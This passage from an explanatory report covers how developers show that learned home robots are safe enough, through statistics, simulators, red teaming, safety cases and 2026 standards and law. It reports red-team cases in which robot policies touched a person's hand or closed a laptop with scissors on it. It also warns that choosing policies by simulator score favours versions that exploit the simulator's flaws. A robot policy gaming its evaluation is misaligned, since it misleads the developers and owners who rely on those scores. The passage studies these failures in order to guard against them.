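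In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses higher-risk devices before sale. Manufacturers must tell the notified body about substantial planned changes, and it decides whether the changes need further assessment. The 2017 regulation has no direct equivalent of the American change plan. It requires manufacturers to keep monitoring devices after sale and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died.

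For now, surgical autonomy also relies on a supervising clinician. A surgeon can judge whether the patient is suitable, whether the instruments are in the right place and whether the policy should start, but catching a sudden error is much harder. At the rabbit experiment's speed cap of 50 millimetres per second, an instrument travels 35 millimetres in the 0.7 seconds a person might take to react, far enough to reach the wrong organ.

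## Showing that a robot is safe enough: testing, safety cases and standards

A surgeon watches a surgical robot throughout an operation, but nobody will watch a home robot all day, so its maker has to show before selling it that it will rarely hurt anyone. This requires a numerical target, for example fewer than one injury per 100,000 working hours.

### How many clean hours are enough?

Suppose injuries occur independently, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that none occurs in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A robot with a high rate is unlikely to produce a clean record, and the rate at which the chance of one falls to 5% satisfies

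$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ hours without an injury, $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the hourly injury rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the bound to one injury per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working four hours a day, would log that many hours in 75 days.

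The same reasoning applies to counted trials. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% if the confidence level is lowered to 90%. Many published robot experiments are about this size, which is too small to distinguish a robot that never hurts anyone from one that hurts someone on one errand in thirty.

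A single injury raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The company would then need 474,000 hours in total, which means another 44 days without a second injury. To have a good chance of passing the original test, a robot has to be much safer than the target. One that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 hours without an injury, while one that is ten times safer has a 74% chance.

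A target of one injury per 100,000 hours is modest. If 10,000 robots that just met it each worked four hours a day, they would injure someone every two and a half days on average. For injuries that need hospital treatment, a company might want fewer than one in 10 million hours. Showing this would take more than 20 years with 1,000 robots each working four hours a day.

The calculation also treats every hour as equally informative, which overstates the evidence. If toddlers live in only 5% of the test homes, just 15,000 of the 300,000 hours provide evidence about the risk to toddlers, and the bound for those homes is 20 injuries per 100,000 hours. If owners report only half of all injuries, every bound doubles. Trials that share an operator or a setup may also fail together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that in some scenarios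 a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few, possibly because a long run without failures can mean the tests were too alike to count separately.

### What a software update does to the evidence

Retraining can change every weight in a network, so hours collected with the old version don't count as hours with the new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the strict rule that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version that ran in them. A company with 1,000 robots and monthly updates collects at most about 120,000 hours on each version, so under this rule it can show at best that its robots cause fewer than 2.5 injuries per 100,000 hours.

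Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful, and some methods give it partial credit. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now drives in the same city in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and, before any testing, 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000. The method calculates the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is compatible with these beliefs and the clean record.

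In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. Added to 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises the assessor's confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios from 84.4% to 89.9%. Further winter driving adds less and less. The assessor assumed most of the final confidence at the start, so the result depends heavily on whether there were good grounds for that assumption.

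That calculation assumes the software doesn't change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the approach to new versions, if the assessor can say how the old and new failure rates are related. With ordinary software, an engineer can often point to the few lines that changed, but a retrained policy has no equivalent. It may spill less tea on average but behave worse around toddlers.

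Companies can at least limit the damage by releasing an update in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls this "confidence bootstrapping", where evidence from each stage has to justify the exposure in the next. The rule of three gives a rough schedule. After $n$ hours without an injury, the injury rate is probably below $3/n$, so another $n/3$ hours should cause at most one injury on average. Starting from 12,000 injury-free hours, a company would need twelve steps to pass 300,000.

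A proof can also replace some of the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that may fail at most once in a billion runs. Testing alone would take three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all but a fraction $w$ of the inputs, only that fraction needs testing, and the number of runs is multiplied by $w$. For the home robot, a proof that ruled out injury in 99% of working hours would leave 3,000 hours to test instead of 300,000. But testers would have to stage those 3,000 hours deliberately, because it would take 300,000 hours of ordinary use to encounter them. The proof's assumptions also have to hold in real homes, including those with glass doors.

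### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but its results are off by an unknown amount. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure that error with a small number of real trials and correct for it. Their method, SureSim, pairs each of $n$ real trials with a simulated copy and adds $N$ further simulated runs. In its simplest version, the estimated success rate is

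$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i),$$

where $f$ is a simulated result and $Y$ a real one. Say a policy succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated runs. In 60 paired trials it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 39 times in reality, which is 10 percentage points less. The corrected estimate is 70%.

The extra simulation narrows the uncertainty only if simulated and real results are correlated. Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials at a time. For a policy trained on one task, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and the method reduced the real trials needed by over 25%. For the VLA π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, both the correlation (−0.05) and the reduction disappeared. They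 tried up to 50,000 simulated runs and found that more simulation stops helping beyond a point, because the uncertainty in the correction remains.

The method helps much less with injuries. Sixty paired trials will almost certainly contain none, so the correction will be zero. But by the rule of three, the real robot could hurt someone in up to 5% of runs that look harmless in simulation. Even if the method cut the 300,000 hours by 25%, 225,000 would remain.

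### Simulators learned from video

In a conventional simulator, someone has to model every mug, cloth and puddle. A learned world simulator instead uses a video world model, like the one in *SafeDojo*, to predict the images the policy receives. The policy outputs its next movements, and the model uses them to continue the video.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a simulator from the video generator Veo 2, which they trained further on robot recordings. They used it to compare eight versions of a vision-language-action (VLA) model on five two-armed tasks, and checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately. It also predicted that a new object to handle would reduce success most, followed by a new background and then extra clutter, which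 matched the real trials. It underestimated success rates throughout.

Newer simulators run for longer and need less human work. In *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), rollouts last 30 seconds instead of 8, and a vision-language model scores them in place of human raters. Across eight policies, the scores correlated with a real-world leaderboard at 0.989, and the comparison took 100 hours on one graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) was compared with a conventional simulator rather than a real robot. It ranked eight policies in the same order as that simulator, and its success rates differed by 2.8 percentage points on average.

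These numbers are impressive for a developer who wants to pick the best of eight policies, but they are weak evidence about safety. A correlation near 1 means that better policies get better scores, but the estimated rates could still all be too low or too high. Predicting the outcome of a single run is also much harder than ranking policies. *WorldLine* (2026) reports 74% accuracy at predicting single runs, the best of the simulators it compares. If the policy rarely causes harm, accidents that the simulator wrongly predicts can far outnumber real ones, as false alarms do with a runtime monitor.

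Overestimating a robot's success rate is worse than underestimating it. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that when a grasp failed, ordinary video models tended to show it succeeding. The paper's training method cut the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. A video of a false success can still look realistic, and *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concluded from 324,000 simulated segments that realism matters less than whether the video keeps following the robot's actions over a long run.

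*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. If developers use the simulator to improve a policy and keep whichever version scores best, they will tend to select versions that exploit such flaws.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Red teaming means searching deliberately for situations in which a system fails. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards to ordinary scenes, then ran the policy in the simulator. They kept only scenes in which the instruction and starting image weren't enough to tell whether the robot would act safely. The robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and it closed a laptop when told to, even though a pair of scissors lay on the keyboard. Both failures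 also happened when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props.

A simulator is excellent for flagging scenes where a robot might move unsafely, because a false alarm leads only to one check with props. But the results don't give an injury rate. If 30 of 1,000 edited scenes lead to unsafe movements, that doesn't mean the robot will be unsafe 3% of the time in a home, because testers chose the scenes for their danger.

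Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, do without simulated movement altogether:

1. An image editor changes the starting images, for example by adding a person or changing the light.
2. The policy's network processes each edited image, and software measures how far its internal features lie from those for ordinary images.
3. An image beyond a threshold counts as abnormal. The developers set the threshold so that, in ordinary conditions, the share of abnormal images equals the known failure rate.
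4. For each new condition, the share of images that are not abnormal is the predicted success rate.

In more than 500 real trials under twelve conditions, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. People might have predicted less accurately, since changing the height of the table cut one policy's success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made hardly any difference. When the team collected extra training data in the three conditions with the worst predictions, success there rose two- to sevenfold. However, the method predicts task failure rather than injury, and the trials included the person by the table only as a distraction.

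### Is the new version better?

Developers often run two policies until one looks better and then stop, which biases the result. If they check five times at equal intervals with an ordinary 5% test, the chance of declaring a difference where there is none rises to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that allows a check after every trial while keeping this error rate at the chosen level. STEP sets stopping rules in advance for every possible score, up to a maximum number of trials.

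STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind. It separated two towel-folding policies, with success rates of 56% and 92%, after 19 to 23 trials of each, whereas the team had run 50. Small differences still take many trials to detect. In another comparison, STEP had not separated policies with success rates of 59% and 68% after 100 trials of each. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident decision would require allowing for about 500 trials.

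Comparing injury rates this way would be slow and unacceptable. A company would need about 50 injuries, over 1.8 million hours with each version, to distinguish a version that injures one person per 100,000 hours from one that injures two, with the common error rates of 5% for false positives and 20% for false negatives. It therefore has to compare the versions on more frequent, less harmful events.

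### Near misses and severity

Near misses are the obvious proxy for injuries. If there is one injury for every 100 near misses, the target of one injury per 100,000 hours corresponds to one near miss per 1,000 hours. Running a fleet of 1,000 robots for less than a day is enough to check that rate. But this requires knowing the ratio, and a policy update can change it. For example, an updated policy that passes children more smoothly but more closely may trigger fewer hard stops and cause more injuries.

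Sinha and colleagues want continuous evaluation after release, as is standard for self-driving cars, with measures that distinguish failures by severity. One such measure is a weighted sum of incidents, counting, say, 1 for a near miss, 10 for contact without injury and 100 for a minor injury. A version of a policy with 300 near misses and 5 contacts would then score 350, the same as a version with 40 near misses, 1 contact and 3 minor injuries. Most parents would not consider the two equally safe, so a company should also publish the number of incidents in each class and the hours the robots worked.

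Fixed thresholds for each kind of failure avoid this trade-off. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a release test in which a policy must meet five limits at once, including no collisions, successful grasps in at least 92% of trials and dropped objects in at most 3%. The limits have to suit the task, because at 50 errands a day, a 3% drop rate means three dropped mugs every two days. A result of "no collisions" means little without the number of trials, since the upper bound on the collision rate is still 3 divided by that number.

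### A safety case for the tea

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulation makes safety cases mandatory for nuclear power, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) notes. Engineers often draw them as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists its six elements: goals, strategies, solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications. A small case for the tea robot could look like this:

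| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The robot scalds a child in fewer than one in a million tea errands |
| Context | A flat without stairs, at most 0.5 m/s, mugs with a locking lid |
| Strategy | Split a scald into contact with the child and a spill after contact |
| Solution 1 | 3,000 errands past a moving child dummy without contact: at most 1 contact in 1,000 errands |
| Solution 2 | 3,000 knocks against a full mug without a spill: at most 1 spill in 1,000 contacts |
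| Assumption | The dummy moves like a child, and the knocks are as hard as real ones |
| Justification | Why one in a million is acceptable |

Multiplying the two bounds gives one in a million, with at least 90% confidence that both hold. This argument uses 6,000 tests instead of the three million errands needed to test the goal directly, but it holds only if the assumptions are true and the strategy has left nothing out.

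A critic can now challenge each line of this argument. The robot could trip and throw the mug at a child it never touches, a branch the argument leaves out. A four-year-old may open the lid. The justification is also weak, because 10,000 robots making two cups a day would scald a child every 50 days. Updating the policy invalidates the errands past the dummy, which took about 150 hours at three minutes each, but the lid tests remain valid. Makers who update often therefore have a good reason to base as much of the argument as possible on parts that don't change.

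*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a six-stage process for building the safety case for the learned part alongside the network itself. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a network that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, a narrow task with right and wrong answers, and lists 34 pieces of evidence that developers must produce. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the process to learned control, using a simulated delivery vehicle as its example and leaving a physical robot to future work. Both applications are much narrower than that of a VLA that accepts any instruction from its owner.

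### Why engineers put a simple channel beside the network

Functional safety concerns the functions that must work for a machine to stay safe, such as an emergency stop or a speed limiter. Engineers rate each function. In ISO 13849-1, performance level d means between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million, and level e is ten times stricter. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions that work continuously, SIL 2 covers the same range as level d, and SIL 3 covers the same range as level e. The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way.

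Nobody tests a stop button for three million hours to show this. Engineers calculate the rate from known failure rates of the parts. Suppose a stop function has two channels, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test every 24 hours finds any failure. Both channels fail independently between two tests at a rate of

$$(10^{-5})^2 \times 24 = 2.4 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per hour.}$$

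If 2% of failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as a power surge, they add $2 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour. The total is about one dangerous failure in five million hours, which is within level d. The rating also requires a controlled design process, because this calculation covers only parts that break.

This calculation doesn't work for a neural network. A network can overlook a child in a red jumper without any part having failed, so the rate of such errors can't be calculated from the failure rates of parts. Adding a second copy of the network doesn't help, since it produces the same wrong output from the same image. That leaves testing, which takes 300,000 hours to support a far weaker claim.

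A learned policy can be much less reliable if a simple safety-rated channel backs it up. Suppose the policy commands a dangerous speed near a person once in 1,000 hours. A speed limiter that fails once in a million hours and has a daily self-test is out of action 0.0012% of the time. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command will coincide with a failed limiter about once in 80 million hours. Testing alone would need about 250 million hours without such an event to support that figure.

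The rating covers whether the function works, not whether its limit is right. A perfectly reliable force limiter set for healthy adults does not protect a toddler. The rating also covers only what a simple device can measure. A rated laser scanner can detect an object within a metre, but it can't distinguish a child from a chair or hot tea from cold tea.

### Standards and law in December 2026

ISO 13482 is the international standard closest to home robots. Its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace the 2014 edition but was still a final draft in the approval phase in mid-2026. It covers personal and commercial service robots and excludes industrial and medical ones. The draft circulated in 2024 has separate clauses on stopping, speed, force, stability and object sensing, and a binding annex on the required performance of safety functions. Its clause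 on autonomous decisions and actions takes up little more than one of the draft's 124 pages, and none of the clause headings mentions machine learning or retraining.

Other standards leave much the same gap. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, sets requirements for the safety functions of industrial robots, whatever program chooses the movements. In 2025 a working group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that need active control to stay upright, such as humanoids, which can fall when an emergency stop ends that control. Its scope is also industrial. UL 3300 covers robots for homes and shops in North America, but it deals mainly with electrical, fire and mechanical hazards.

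Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, an independent body must assess any system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning before it is sold if it performs a safety function. Machines with such behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. An unplanned software change that adds a hazard can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment.

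Three points remain unclear for home robots. The regulation excludes many household appliances, and a humanoid that does the laundry might count as one, although the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking the standard to the regulation. A network whose weights are fixed after training may not count as "self-evolving". It is also hard to state a "defined task" for a robot marketed as able to take any request. The rule on safety functions also gives makers a reason to keep the network out of those functions. This is sensible for controlling speed and force, but it could discourage makers from adding a learned check for hazards such as hot tea or bleach, which no simple channel can replace.

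The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. It sets no figure for accuracy or robustness. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

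Liability law applies after a robot has caused harm. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new product liability directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product and lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so a maker can be liable for an update that makes a robot dangerous.

In the United States, a company can sell a home robot without federal approval, but it must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The company has to decide what counts as a defect, and it may not include a rare error by a network that otherwise works as designed. In early 2026, China's industry ministry published a framework for humanoid robot standards that includes a part on safety and ethics. The framework lists the areas in which committees should write standards but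 sets no limits itself.

None of these rules sets a maximum injury rate for home robots or a minimum number of incident-free hours that a maker must show, either before the first sale or after retraining. A company that meets them all could still send a new policy to 10,000 homes overnight after only a few hundred trials.
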